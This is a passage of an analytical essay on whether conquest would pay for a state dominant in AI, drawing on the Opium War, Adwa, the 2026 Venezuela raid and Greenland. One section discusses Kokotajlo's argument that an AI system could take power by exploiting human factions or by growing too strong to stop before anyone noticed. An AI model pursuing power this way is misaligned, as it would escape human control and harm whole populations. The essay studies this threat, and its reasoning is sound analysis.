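The table below shows how much each of these assumptions matters to the rough calculation for the Gulf. It uses the same illustrative figures, in billions of dollars a year. It assumes that replacing a soldier with machines costs $100,000 a year, and that forgone civilian work makes up $150,000 of the $1 million cost of a soldier.

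| Change | Oil income | Garrison | Lost trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 1,100 | 50 | −800 |
| Soldiers would have produced nothing at home | 350 | 935 | 50 | −635 |
| The population has no value as a trading partner | 350 | 1,100 | 0 | −750 |
| Resource rents double | 700 | 1,100 | 50 | −450 |
| Resource rents quadruple | 1,400 | 1,100 | 50 | +250 |
| Machines replace half the soldiers | 350 | 605 | 50 | −305 |
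| Machines replace nine-tenths of the soldiers | 350 | 209 | 50 | +91 |
| Rents double and machines replace half the soldiers | 700 | 605 | 50 | +45 |

Cheaper occupation reverses the result most easily. If machines replaced nine-tenths of the garrison, conquest would pay as long as the machines cost less than about $190,000 a year for each soldier replaced. Rents would have to more than triple to reverse the result. The last row may be the most worrying, because two moderate changes together produce a small profit, though each alone would leave a large loss.

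Losing the population's economic value makes little difference by itself, but it would matter more if it let the conqueror guard only the oilfields, pipelines and ports. With a fifth of the original garrison, the cost would fall to $220 billion and conquest would bring in $80 billion a year, even without robots. Whether conquest pays therefore depends heavily on the size of the garrison. Because a limited seizure could appear profitable, the estimate also suggests that economics alone may not explain why the United States has not seized the oil. Other oil producers might have cut off supplies, and saboteurs could have attacked whatever the Americans tried to hold.

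Cheap human labour has a small effect too, since most of the cost of a modern soldier is equipment, transport and supplies. Their opportunity cost could be very high in a fast-growing automated economy. At one doubling a month, a robot that spent a year guarding an oilfield could instead have helped produce thousands more, so the leading state would have better uses for its machines than occupying a neighbour.

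That would change when the boom reached the limits of the leader's own land and energy. Extra machines would then be of little use at home, so sending them abroad would sacrifice almost no domestic production, and good sites in other countries would be worth more than ever. If Coe and Markowitz are right about opportunity cost, a weaker state with valuable land could be safer during the dominant state's explosive growth than after it slowed.

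Whether conquest pays would also depend on how the dominant state used its AI. If AI improved civilian and military work equally, *a* and *m* would rise together and the cost of conquest would stay the same, though rents might go up. If the state put more effort into weapons, surveillance and automated logistics, the cost would fall. The pattern since 1950 may not hold, because software that can direct a warehouse robot may need only modest changes to direct a military one.

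### Cheap wars that settle less

The most important row of the table is based on the assumption that machines could keep a conquered region under control. Gartzke gives reasons to doubt this. Armies have long wanted to replace soldiers with machines, but fighting requires so many judgements that humans had to stay in combat. As machines take over those judgements, a state can attack at less risk to its own people. He expects conflict to become "more frequent, but less definitive", and thinks the trends that reduced wars over territory could reverse. Automation should also strengthen ground forces in particular, which an occupier needs to hold territory.

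Gartzke expects wars between robots to be less definitive because they would give each side less information. Fighting usually helps to end a dispute by showing both sides who is stronger and how much the other is prepared to suffer. When robots fight robots, the losers learn that the other side has better robots, but they learn less about whether its government would accept heavy casualties, because it has not had to accept any. They may therefore keep fighting in the hope that that government will lose interest. Gartzke also fears that states would be more tempted to attack civilians, since destroying machines might not hurt an opponent enough to make it give way.

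He mostly discusses adversaries that both use machines. A dominant state could have such an advantage that its opponent would know how an all-out war would end. The opponent would find it harder to predict how long the occupier would stay. An occupier that lost only machines could stay for decades, but it would also have less need to leave its victims in peace.

Cheap weapons also make an oil industry easier to sabotage. In September 2019 an attack with drones and missiles briefly stopped about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. If repeated sabotage cut a conqueror's income by half, the mostly automated garrison in the table would go from a profit of $91 billion to a loss of $84 billion. Better defences might prevent this, but they would have to protect hundreds of kilometres of pipeline from saboteurs who need to reach only a few points. A solar farm would be less vulnerable in one respect,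 because breaking one panel does not stop the others, but the cables that carry the electricity away would still be a target.

### Buying, threatening or seizing

A weaker state might agree to sell a resource, or even to join the buyer's country. If it refuses, the dominant state could use force, which Gartzke observes works best for tangible things such as an oilfield. Changing a government's policies, by contrast, requires some cooperation from that government. A mining contract falls in between, because the ore is tangible but the dominant state may still want local officials to manage the mine.

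A very rich state might seem to have no reason to seize oil it could buy. The $350 billion a year in the Gulf example is a little over 1% of American output. If the American economy grew twelvefold and the price stayed the same, that share would fall to about a tenth of 1%. Few governments would start a war and take responsibility for 55 million people to save so little.

The price of oil might rise, however, because owners of a scarce resource can charge more as buyers become richer. In 1973 and 1974 oil exporters raised the price roughly fourfold. Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, said in early 1975 that he would not rule out force if the industrial world faced strangulation, but the United States went on paying. In an automated economy the bill could be much larger. If half of a country's income went to the owners of land and resources, and half of those resources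 lay abroad, a quarter of its income would go to foreigners every year, which would be a large expense even for a very rich country.

Competition between owners would only partly protect buyers from high prices. Many countries have sunny deserts, so none could charge far more than the others for a similar site. But if there were too few sites for all the world's machines, every site's price would rise even if the owners made no agreement to raise it. And the owner of a well-placed harbour may have no competitors.

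Buyers also need to know that a deal will last. A company cannot move a mine once it has built it, and the host government may later raise taxes on the mine or nationalise it. Brooks acknowledges that threats to foreign investments have tempted states into conquest in the past. He thinks companies have reduced this danger by spreading their operations across many countries, but this works better for factories than for rare mineral deposits.

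The threat of seizure limits what the owners can charge for their oil. At present, taking and holding the Gulf's oil would cost $1,150 billion a year in the example, including lost trade. The owners can charge the full market price, because a buyer would lose money by fighting over $350 billion. With the mostly automated garrison, seizure would cost only $259 billion a year. A dominant state that cared only about money would then refuse to pay more than that, and the owners might have to give up at least $91 billion a year even without an invasion.

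A threat is the cheapest method if the owner believes it, because the dominant state then pays neither for a war nor the full price. It could also use force briefly to make the owner agree and then withdraw, as the United States tried to do in Venezuela in 2026. The danger is again that the owner misjudges the dominant state's strength. Suppose the Gulf states still believed that an occupation would cost more than a trillion dollars and insisted on $350 billion a year. The dominant state, knowing that the real figure was $259 billion, might invade, even though both sides would have done better with a sale at $240 billion.

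## Britain and Qing China, 1839 to 1842: a wide technological gap in practice

In 1839 China's government misjudged a stronger opponent in much the same way. The Qing dynasty had banned opium, but British merchants smuggled it in from India and used the proceeds to buy tea. That spring an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, forced foreign merchants at Canton (now Guangzhou) to hand over about 1,400 tonnes of the drug, which he destroyed. Britain fought the First Opium War to get compensation and better terms of trade. It had far better weapons and won nearly every battle, but the only territory it kept was the small island of Hong Kong.

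### Steamships against a larger army

Early in the fighting, in November 1839, two British frigates fought 29 Chinese vessels near Canton and destroyed or damaged several, with one British sailor wounded. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, a history project, Lin gave no hint of a defeat in his report, and the emperor believed his forces had won a great victory. He grasped the danger only in August 1840, when a British fleet reached the approaches to Beijing. He had underestimated Britain partly because his own officials misled him, whereas Japan had to hide its strength from Russia in 1904.

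The Qing had roughly 220,000 soldiers in the four coastal provinces where the war took place. Britain began with about 4,000 men and ended with 12,000, many of them Indian. But the Qing troops were scattered among garrisons, while the British could choose where to land. At Chinkiang (Zhenjiang), the last major battle, about 7,000 attackers faced close to 3,000 defenders.

Steamships allowed Britain to carry the war up China's rivers. Most British warships still relied on sails and needed deep water, but the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer owned by the East India Company (the trading company that governed much of India), needed only six feet of water when fully loaded. It could move regardless of wind and tide, land troops on a shallow shore and tow the big sailing ships within range of a fort. In its first battle, in January 1841, its crew landed some 600 Indian soldiers and blew up a war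 junk with a rocket. Two months later the *Nemesis* joined a small squadron in a winding channel that the Chinese thought no foreign ship could enter. In three days the squadron captured six forts and destroyed nine junks, with three men wounded.

In the summer of 1842 the main British fleet, which by then had ten steamers, sailed up the Yangtze to Chinkiang, 150 miles from the sea, where the river meets the Grand Canal. Beijing relied on the canal for grain from the south, so the British could put pressure on the capital without marching on it. They took Chinkiang in July and went on to Nanking (Nanjing), where the emperor's envoys accepted their terms in August.

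A report to the British government in 1847 put British combat casualties at 69 killed and 451 wounded, and Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, or about 35 to 38 for each British one. A lower estimate of about 7,600 Chinese casualties still gives a ratio of nearly 15 to 1. Disease killed far more British men than the Qing army did, with 448 deaths between mid-July and December 1840 alone, more than six times the number killed in combat during the whole war.

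British superiority also depended on the weather. In May 1841 a village militia, armed mostly with hoes and spears, surrounded a detachment of Indian soldiers near Canton in a rainstorm that made their muskets misfire. The villagers killed one and wounded 15 before help arrived.

### An island, five ports and 21 million dollars

The war could have ended nineteen months earlier, on much better terms for China than those it finally accepted. In January 1841 the British negotiator, Charles Elliot, agreed a draft settlement with Lin's successor, Qishan, but both governments rejected it. The emperor thought Qishan had given away too much and had him sentenced to death, but later reduced the sentence to banishment. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, dismissed Elliot for accepting too little, and called Hong Kong "a barren island with hardly a house upon it".

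| | Draft settlement, January 1841 | Treaty of Nanking, August 1842 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Hong Kong Island, with limits on British rights | Hong Kong Island, permanently |
| Ports open to British trade | Canton | Canton, Amoy, Foochow, Ningpo and Shanghai |
| Payment in silver dollars | 6 million | 21 million |
| Chusan, an island the British had occupied | Britain withdraws | Britain stays until China has paid and opened the ports |

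The treaty also ended the monopoly of the Canton merchants through whom foreigners had been required to trade, and promised a fixed tariff. A supplementary treaty in 1843 exempted British subjects from Chinese courts and gave Britain any privilege that China later granted to another country.

Of the 21 million dollars, 12 million were for Britain's military expenses, 6 million for the opium and 3 million for debts that Chinese merchants owed. A strong state that expects the loser to pay for the war has little reason to accept less than it could win by fighting.

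Lin had warned the emperor against making concessions to the British because "the more they get the more they demand". The next sixty years largely proved him right. In 1860, after a second war, Britain took the Kowloon peninsula, opposite Hong Kong, and in 1898 it obtained a 99-year lease on the land behind it. But resistance did not protect China either. After refusing the first settlement, it had to open four more ports and pay another 15 million dollars.

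### Why Britain did not try to rule China

One explanation is that governing China would have required too many soldiers. At the 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants used for the Gulf, occupying a country of around 400 million people would have taken 8 million soldiers, and the United Kingdom's entire population was about 27 million. That ratio is too strict, since the East India Company held India with perhaps 250,000 soldiers, or little more than one per thousand inhabitants. Most of them were Indian, and Indian taxes paid for them. At the Company's ratio, occupying China would still have taken half a million soldiers, about 40 times the force that Britain sent. The Company had also built up its rule over most of a century by playing Indian rulers against each other, whereas China still had a single government.

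At the same time, Britain was learning in Afghanistan how dangerous an occupation could be. In January 1842 Afghan fighters destroyed a British and Indian force of about 4,500 soldiers as it retreated from Kabul, where no steamer could reach it.

The powers annexed land with few people and left the populous provinces under Qing rule, which also fits this explanation. Hong Kong Island had about 7,500 inhabitants when Britain annexed it. Between 1858 and 1860 Russia took roughly a million square kilometres of thinly populated land north of China's present border, without fighting a war for it.

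A second explanation is that Britain could get what it wanted through trade. The *Hong Kong Annual Report, 1953*, published by the colonial government, states that Elliot's replacement, Sir Henry Pottinger, was instructed to obtain one or more islands or, if China preferred, a treaty guaranteeing British merchants security and freedom of commerce. Lord Aberdeen, the new foreign secretary, then called permanent territory in China undesirable. "A secure and well regulated trade is all we desire," he said. He regarded the occupied islands as military bases and possible bargaining counters. A colonial government had an interest in making its founders look moderate, but the choice offered to China is hard to explain if London was determined to have land.

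Britain got Hong Kong anyway, partly because messages took months to arrive. Pottinger had moved his headquarters there in February 1842 and had probably decided to keep the island before Aberdeen's instructions could reach him. Trade did not satisfy Britain for long. Sales of British goods disappointed the merchants, and in 1856 Britain went to war with China again, this time alongside France, to open more ports and legalize opium.

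The third explanation, that rival powers held Britain back, is weak for 1842. No other state had a fleet in Chinese waters that could have stopped Britain, and the United States and France signed similar treaties in 1844. Rivals mattered much more by the end of the century. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made Japan return the Liaodong peninsula, which it had just won from China.

Cost and trade therefore explain British restraint better than rivalry does. A state dominant in AI might face no rivals, and machines could make occupation cheaper. It might also care less about trade than Britain did. Britain needed Chinese buyers for its opium and Chinese growers for its tea, but a state that wants ore or a site for solar panels may not need local people as buyers or suppliers.

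### How Ethiopia defeated Italy

Ethiopia fared much better against a European army half a century later. Italy claimed that an 1889 treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate, but Emperor Menelik II denied this. On 1 March 1896 his army defeated an Italian force near Adwa, in Ethiopia's northern mountains. The Italian side had fewer than 18,000 men, including troops from its colony of Eritrea. Roughly 6,000 of them died and 3,000 were captured. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October but kept Eritrea.

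Menelik had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery. European governments and dealers competed for his business. Italy had supplied thousands of rifles while it still hoped to control him, and he could still use them after Italy became an enemy. China had no such chance to rearm. Lin bought one British merchant ship, the *Cambridge*, and fitted it with guns, but the British blew it up in February 1841.

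Ethiopia also had about 100,000 soldiers, more than five times as many as the Italian side. Large armies were of little use without modern weapons. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, some 50,000 men, many with only spears and swords, attacked about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with machine guns. More than 10,000 attackers died, compared with about 50 defenders.

Terrain helped turn the Italian defeat into a disaster. The Italians advanced at night through mountains, in separate columns and with poor maps. One brigade ended up miles ahead of the others, and the Ethiopians overwhelmed it before help could arrive. But the country was hard on Menelik too. His army had almost run out of food and might have had to disperse within days if the Italian commander had waited, but the commander's prime minister had been goading him by telegram.

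Imported arms look decisive because they let Ethiopia take advantage of its larger army. But Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and took the capital in seven months. The technological gap had taken about forty years to reopen. At the tenfold pace of progress that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts, it could reopen in about four.

In *Power over Peoples* (2010), the historian Daniel Headrick draws on five centuries of such reversals to argue that a technological advantage works only in particular environments, and only until opponents learn to counter it. Spaniards conquered Mexico and Peru within a few years but failed for centuries to subdue the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had learned to fight on horseback. Disease kept Europeans out of most of Africa's interior until quinine protected them from malaria. The *Nemesis* fits this pattern, since it was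 formidable on a river but would have been useless in the Afghan mountains. AI might fit it less well. A steamer could not be redesigned mid-campaign, but a state with far better AI could keep inventing new weapons as its opponents adapted, provided it could build and test them quickly enough.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Writers on AI have mostly drawn on older cases, the conquests of the early sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can conquer a large region with only a modest advantage. He writes about an AI system that seizes power for itself, but the argument applies equally to a state.

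Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in a little over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him as a hostage. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

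Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain this. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest to the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests and their victims had no chance to acquire. An AI system might not need such experience if it was clever enough. He adds that he is not a historian, and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

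One objection is that local people did most of the fighting. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies who resented Aztec rule. A commenter on Katja Grace's reading guide made this point in 2014 and added that the allies wrongly expected to stay in a favoured position afterwards. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI could also work through human factions, perhaps by advising one side in a war. His reply is persuasive, but it changes what the precedent shows. Cortés could not have defeated everyone in Mexico at once, but he had enough power to become the most useful ally in a war that many people already wanted.

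The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. A weaker state that helped a dominant state against a neighbour it disliked would run the same risk. Britain had fewer chances to recruit such allies in China in 1842. The British hired Chinese labourers and bought supplies, but no province joined them against the emperor.

The other main objection, which Matthew Barnett and other readers argued, is that epidemics had largely destroyed the Aztecs' and Incas' ability to resist. Smallpox swept through Mexico between Cortés's first entry into the capital and his final assault on it, and Pizarro found the Incas in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption. After reading three history books, he dropped that limit, pointing to Afonso, who won without the help of plague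 or civil war.

Afonso is a weaker example than this suggests, because his plan to control the Indian Ocean trade partly failed. He attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 but could not take it, so merchants kept shipping spices to Egypt through the Red Sea. The Opium War is better evidence that technology can be enough to win, because disease killed the invaders and so cannot explain their victory. But Britain had a much larger technological lead than Portugal, and it sought only limited concessions. This is evidence against Kokotajlo's claim that a modest lead is enough for conquest.

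Kokotajlo has also argued that European conquest came before world economic growth accelerated. By his account, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and the East Indies and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth did not rise sharply until about 1850. An AI system, or a state that controlled one, might similarly become too strong to stop before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

The Chinese case supports part of this argument. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth. Britain therefore coerced China while producing far less than half of the world's output, which is Davidson's threshold. The timing fits less well. In 1700 Europeans held only scattered ports in much of Asia, and indigenous peoples still controlled large parts of the Americas. Britain sent an embassy to Beijing in 1793 to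 ask for more ports and an island for its merchants, but the emperor refused. Britain obtained them by force only after it had industrialized and could build iron steamers.

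## Venezuela, 2026: force against a state with oil

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single night. Within days his former deputy was cooperating with a plan for the United States to sell the country's oil, whereas Britain had needed three years to force its terms on China. The United States did not annex any territory. News organisations later reported that American forces had used a commercial AI model in the raid, so the episode is also an early test of whether AI already helps strong states impose their will.

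### Pressure before the raid

Venezuela has the largest proven oil reserves in the world, but mismanagement and American sanctions had helped cut its output to about a third of its late-1990s level. In August 2025 the US government raised its reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest on drug charges from $25 million to $50 million. From September, American forces attacked boats they said were smuggling drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year.

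President Trump also tried to cut off Maduro's oil income. He first halted exports by the American company Chevron, then let them resume on condition that it paid Venezuela's government in oil instead of cash. WLRN's *Trump revised Chevron’s Venezuela deal. Maduro’s oil trader profited* (2025) shows that this worked poorly, because a trading company linked to a businessman close to Maduro's family had sold about $500 million of that oil since July. In December the United States imposed sanctions on the businessman and seized a tanker tied to him, and Trump declared a blockade of all sanctioned tankers entering or leaving Venezuela. In announcing the blockade, he demanded that Venezuela give back the oil, land and other assets he accused it of stealing. He had also been pressing Maduro to leave office.

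### The raid and the reasons for it

A few hours after the attack, Trump said in *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela* (2026) that the defenders had seen American ships offshore and were waiting. He said US forces overwhelmed them after most of the lights in Caracas went out because of "a certain expertise that we have", and that the US lost no soldiers and no equipment. The Singju Post, which published a transcript of the briefing, puts the force at 150 aircraft. Cuba and Venezuela each reported dozens of deaths among their soldiers and security personnel, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

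The capture was brute force in Schelling's sense, because Maduro had no say in it. The United States then turned to coercion. Trump announced that it would "run" Venezuela until a transition, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says US to 'Run Venezuela' for Now* (2026) pointed out that Venezuela's vice-president, legislature and army were still in place and publicly opposed Trump. Michigan Public's *Trump says U.S. will 'run' Venezuela and sell seized oil* (2026) quotes him as unafraid of "boots on the ground", yet no occupation followed. Instead, he threatened to keep the oil embargo and the fleet in place until Venezuela met American demands, said a larger attack was ready, and warned that other Venezuelan leaders could share Maduro's fate.

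In the same statement, Trump gave four reasons for the operation. He said that Maduro had flooded the United States with drugs, that he had sent gangs and released prisoners across the border, that Venezuela had taken oil installations Americans built, and that it was hosting America's foreign adversaries and buying weapons that threatened American interests.

By Trump's account, the first two problems were nearly solved before the raid. He said that attacks on boats had stopped 97% of the drugs arriving by sea and that nobody was getting through the border any more. He also claimed that each boat killed 25,000 people on average. At that rate, four boats would kill more people than the roughly 80,000 who died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2024.

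Oil explains more of what came next. A drug indictment could justify putting Maduro on trial, but not taking charge of his country's exports. Semafor's *Trump says US will run Venezuela following Maduro’s capture* concluded from Trump's answers to reporters that access to oil was central. Trump seems to have cared more about future production than about recovering stolen property. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's projects in 2007, and arbitrators later awarded the company more than $8 billion. The week after the raid, Trump told the company's chief executive that the United States was "not going to look at what people lost in the past", as Semafor's *US gets first $500 million Venezuelan oil deal* (2026) reports. The fourth reason is compatible with this, since a government that controls oil sales can also keep the oil from rivals.

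### Who has sold the oil since

On 7 January the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that his government would sell Venezuela's oil indefinitely, starting with the 30 to 50 million barrels that Trump had said the country would hand over. Dominican Today's *U.S. to control Venezuela’s oil sales indefinitely, Energy Secretary says* (2026) reports that Wright saw this control as essential leverage for reforms. American officials put most of the $500 million from the first sale in an account in Qatar, where they thought creditors could not seize it. The idea of offshore accounts had already alarmed Democrats. Venezuela owed as much as $170 billion, and on 9 January Trump signed an order to keep creditors away from the proceeds. By February sales had passed $1 billion and the money was going to the US Treasury instead of Qatar, according to Mediafax's *Vânzările de petrol din Venezuela depășesc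 1 miliard de dolari*.

The arrangement was still in force in November. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice-president, governs as interim president while Maduro awaits trial in a Brooklyn jail. Martínez Sánchez, in *Revelan que Estados Unidos utilizó inteligencia artificial para la operación contra Maduro*, expects the trial to start in mid-2027. According to Voice of America's *Держдеп США повідомив Голосу Америки, що Вашингтон здійснює "суворий нагляд"*, Rodríguez's government requests money for a particular purpose, the State Department checks the request against a list of permitted spending agreed by the two governments, and the Treasury pays.

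The accounting firm KPMG found that $12.26 billion from oil and other natural resources entered the account between 3 January and 30 September, and $12.11 billion left it. Most of the dollars reached the economy through currency sales by Venezuelan banks. Rodríguez says that 99% of her government's spending from this income goes on public wages and pensions. The consultancy Ecoanalítica estimates that the supply of foreign currency has tripled since 2025, but the bolívar has lost about two-thirds of its value this year.

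According to these figures, the United States has kept almost none of the income, but it can refuse the next payment, which gives it leverage over a government that must pay its employees every month. American companies may still collect some of the resource rent through low selling prices or generous drilling contracts, which would not appear in the account. Chevron told the administration that it could raise its output by 50% within two years.

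This also took far fewer resources than an occupation would have. At the ratio of soldiers to inhabitants used for the Gulf, occupying Venezuela, with its population of about 28 million, would take more than half a million soldiers, to control an income of about $16 billion a year.

### What the AI model did

The model was Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used it in the operation through Palantir, a company whose data-analysis software the Pentagon uses widely. Reuters could not immediately verify this. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Axios that the military had used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, but Axios could not establish what it was used for. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Semana's *Confirman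 que Estados Unidos usó inteligencia artificial para capturar a Nicolás Maduro* cites a Semafor report that Claude was on the screens of officials following the raid.

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has spoken about the episode publicly. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its model in the raid, he worried that the software might stop working in "the next fight like this one". His alarm strongly suggests that the military had come to rely on Claude, though he did not say what Claude did in Caracas.

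Two court rulings in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use add little evidence about Claude's role in the raid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic executive asked about the use of Claude in an operation, but does not describe that use. It also records that Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon he did not object to the use. Semana took a federal appeals court's 25 September ruling as confirmation that Claude played a part in the raid. ENTER.CO's *Claude y la captura de Maduro* is more cautious, because the ruling refers only to a sensitive operation abroad and the link to Maduro comes from news reports that Anthropic submitted. Both outlets agree that the ruling does not show that Claude found him.

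Separately, Trump reportedly consulted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, before Maduro's removal. Lrytas' *D. Trumpui operaciją Venesueloje padėjo suorganizuoti dirbtinis intelektas* (2026) takes this claim from the Independent, which took it from Time. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that AI helped Trump organise the operation, which its text does not support.

The American military therefore probably used Claude, but no public evidence shows that this changed the outcome. Other explanations are easier to support. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says*, reports that the CIA's deputy director credited the agency's cyber intelligence officers with helping troops find and seize Maduro within minutes of landing. Those officers may have used AI too, but that is a guess.

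The United States had also captured a foreign leader before such models existed. In December 1989 it invaded Panama with about 27,000 troops to seize Manuel Noriega, whom American prosecutors had likewise charged with drug trafficking. He held out for two weeks, and 23 American soldiers died. The Caracas raid was much quicker and no Americans died, but 36 years of improvements in sensors, aircraft and intelligence could account for the difference. To show that AI mattered, someone would have to reveal what Claude contributed and whether human analysts could have done the same work in time.

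The raid's success also does not prove that such models are ready for war, because officers may have caught the model's errors or used it only for minor tasks. In Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that systems so prone to error can succeed in any military setting.

### Why Maduro did not give in

Maduro was willing to give up oil but not to leave office, even with an American fleet off his coast. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that his government had offered to give American companies a dominant stake in Venezuela's oil and minerals and to cut back contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms. Washington turned the offer down.

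The political scientist Todd Sechser offers a general explanation of such refusals. He compiled 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied in only about 40% of cases, although most of the threats came from the stronger side. His 2010 article, *Goliath's Curse*, models a target that resists the first demand to discourage a second, which a stronger challenger can make more easily. The challenger often does not know how much the target fears that second demand, so it may offer too little in compensation.

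Maduro had particular reason to doubt that one concession would be enough, because Trump had several grievances and no single act could have satisfied them all. American prosecutors had also charged him with crimes, so he might have lost his freedom even after giving up his office. As an invented example, suppose he valued his office at 4 and his freedom at 6. If he stayed and the Americans seized him, he would lose both, for a total loss of 10. If he left, he would lose 4 for certain and might lose the other 6 later.

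| Chance of capture if he stays | Chance of arrest after he leaves | Expected loss from staying | Expected loss from leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 4.6 | Leave |
| 60% | 50% | 6 | 7 | Stay |
| 95% | 50% | 9.5 | 7 | Leave |
| 30% | 0% | 3 | 4 | Stay |

The threat is equally strong in the first two rows, but he leaves only if he trusts the promise of safety. A larger fleet would make the threat more believable, but not the promise.

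Maduro may also not have believed the threat, as the last row shows. He had survived years of sanctions, American recognition of a rival president in 2019 and a botched landing by mercenaries in 2020. If he put the chance of capture at 30%, staying was the better choice even with a perfect guarantee of safety abroad. His known actions don't show which explanation is right.

Rodríguez's behaviour suggests that mistrust alone does not keep a weak government resisting. Eleven days after the raid, an American official told Semafor that the interim leadership had "fully cooperated", although it had no assurance that the demands would stop there. Her choice differed from Maduro's because the United States wanted control of the oil and was prepared to let her stay in office, and after 3 January she could hardly doubt what would happen if she refused.

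### What the law forbids

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. A demand for a base or a mine, backed by a threat of force, can therefore break the law even if no force is used. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack.

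The Security Council had not authorised any use of force in Venezuela. The American ambassador told it that the raid was a law-enforcement operation against indicted fugitives, but an arrest warrant from a New York court does not give a state the right to send troops into another country. To claim self-defence, the United States would have to treat drug smuggling as an armed attack, which few international lawyers accept. Trump called the raid one of the most precise "attacks on sovereignty" he had seen, then corrected this to "an attack for justice".

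A second rule, Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The Treaty of Nanking would be void under this rule if it were signed today. The United States never ratified the Convention, but in 1973 the International Court of Justice treated the principle as part of general international law.

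Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. Many developing countries wanted to include it, but Western governments objected, and the conference instead condemned it in a separate declaration. So a dominant state that threatened to bomb a country's capital would not get a valid mining contract, but one that cut off the country's access to AI might.

Venezuela's oil arrangement is harder to classify. Rodríguez agreed to it under an explicit threat of force, which Article 52 was meant to prevent. But the two governments may not have concluded a treaty, and the State Department insists that the money belongs to Venezuela. Rodríguez's government is also unlikely to challenge the arrangement while the threat remains. A later government could still do so. Under the Convention, a state can lose its right to object to a treaty by going along with it, but not if the treaty was obtained by force.

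### Who enforces the rule against the strongest state

Conquest has become much rarer since the UN Charter. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), the political scientist Mark Zacher found that about 80% of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% from 1946 to 2000. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 ceased to exist, 50 of them violently, and very few of the violent deaths came after 1945. The small land grabs that Altman counted have continued, especially in places with few people and no garrison.

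Fazal also argues that when the rule against conquest stops strong states from annexing a country, they may replace its leaders instead. Venezuela fits this pattern closely. Its borders have not moved, so it would not appear in a count of conquests for 2026, even though a foreign government now approves its spending.

The rule has worked best when the strongest state enforced it, as when the United States led the war, authorised by the Security Council, that reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. In January 2026 the United States itself used force, and it could veto any resolution against it. The Council held an emergency meeting two days after the raid, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of a dangerous precedent. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay joined Spain in rejecting the operation, while Argentina's president welcomed it.

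Earlier cases ended similarly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion of Panama by 75 votes to 20, but its resolutions are not binding.

Outside condemnation may still have influenced how the United States behaved. The United States presented the raid as an arrest and describes the oil revenue as Venezuela's property, and it could have made neither claim if it had openly annexed the country. The influence of condemnation is hard to separate from that of cost, because running Venezuela directly would have been expensive even if it had been legal. Statistics on conquest also provide little evidence of whether the rule against conquest would restrain a dominant state that wanted to break it, because they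 come mostly from decades when the most powerful country generally supported the rule.

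## Greenland, 2019 to 2026: bases obtained under threat of annexation

Three days after American forces captured Maduro, the White House refused to rule out using the military to take Greenland. The island is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a member of the US-led NATO alliance. President Trump wanted the United States to own the island, but in September 2026 he settled for an agreement that gives the United States two more bases and leaves Greenland Danish.

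The number of troops needed for an occupation cannot explain why. Greenland has 57,000 inhabitants, so at the ratio used for the Gulf, a garrison of about 1,140 could have held it. Denmark also could not have won a war over it. AI played no known part in the dispute, and the United States was far stronger than Denmark long before large language models existed.

### From an offer to a tariff threat

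The United States offered Denmark $100 million in gold for Greenland in 1946, and Denmark declined. Trump revived the idea in August 2019 and compared it to a large real estate deal. When the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the discussion absurd, Trump cancelled a visit to Copenhagen.

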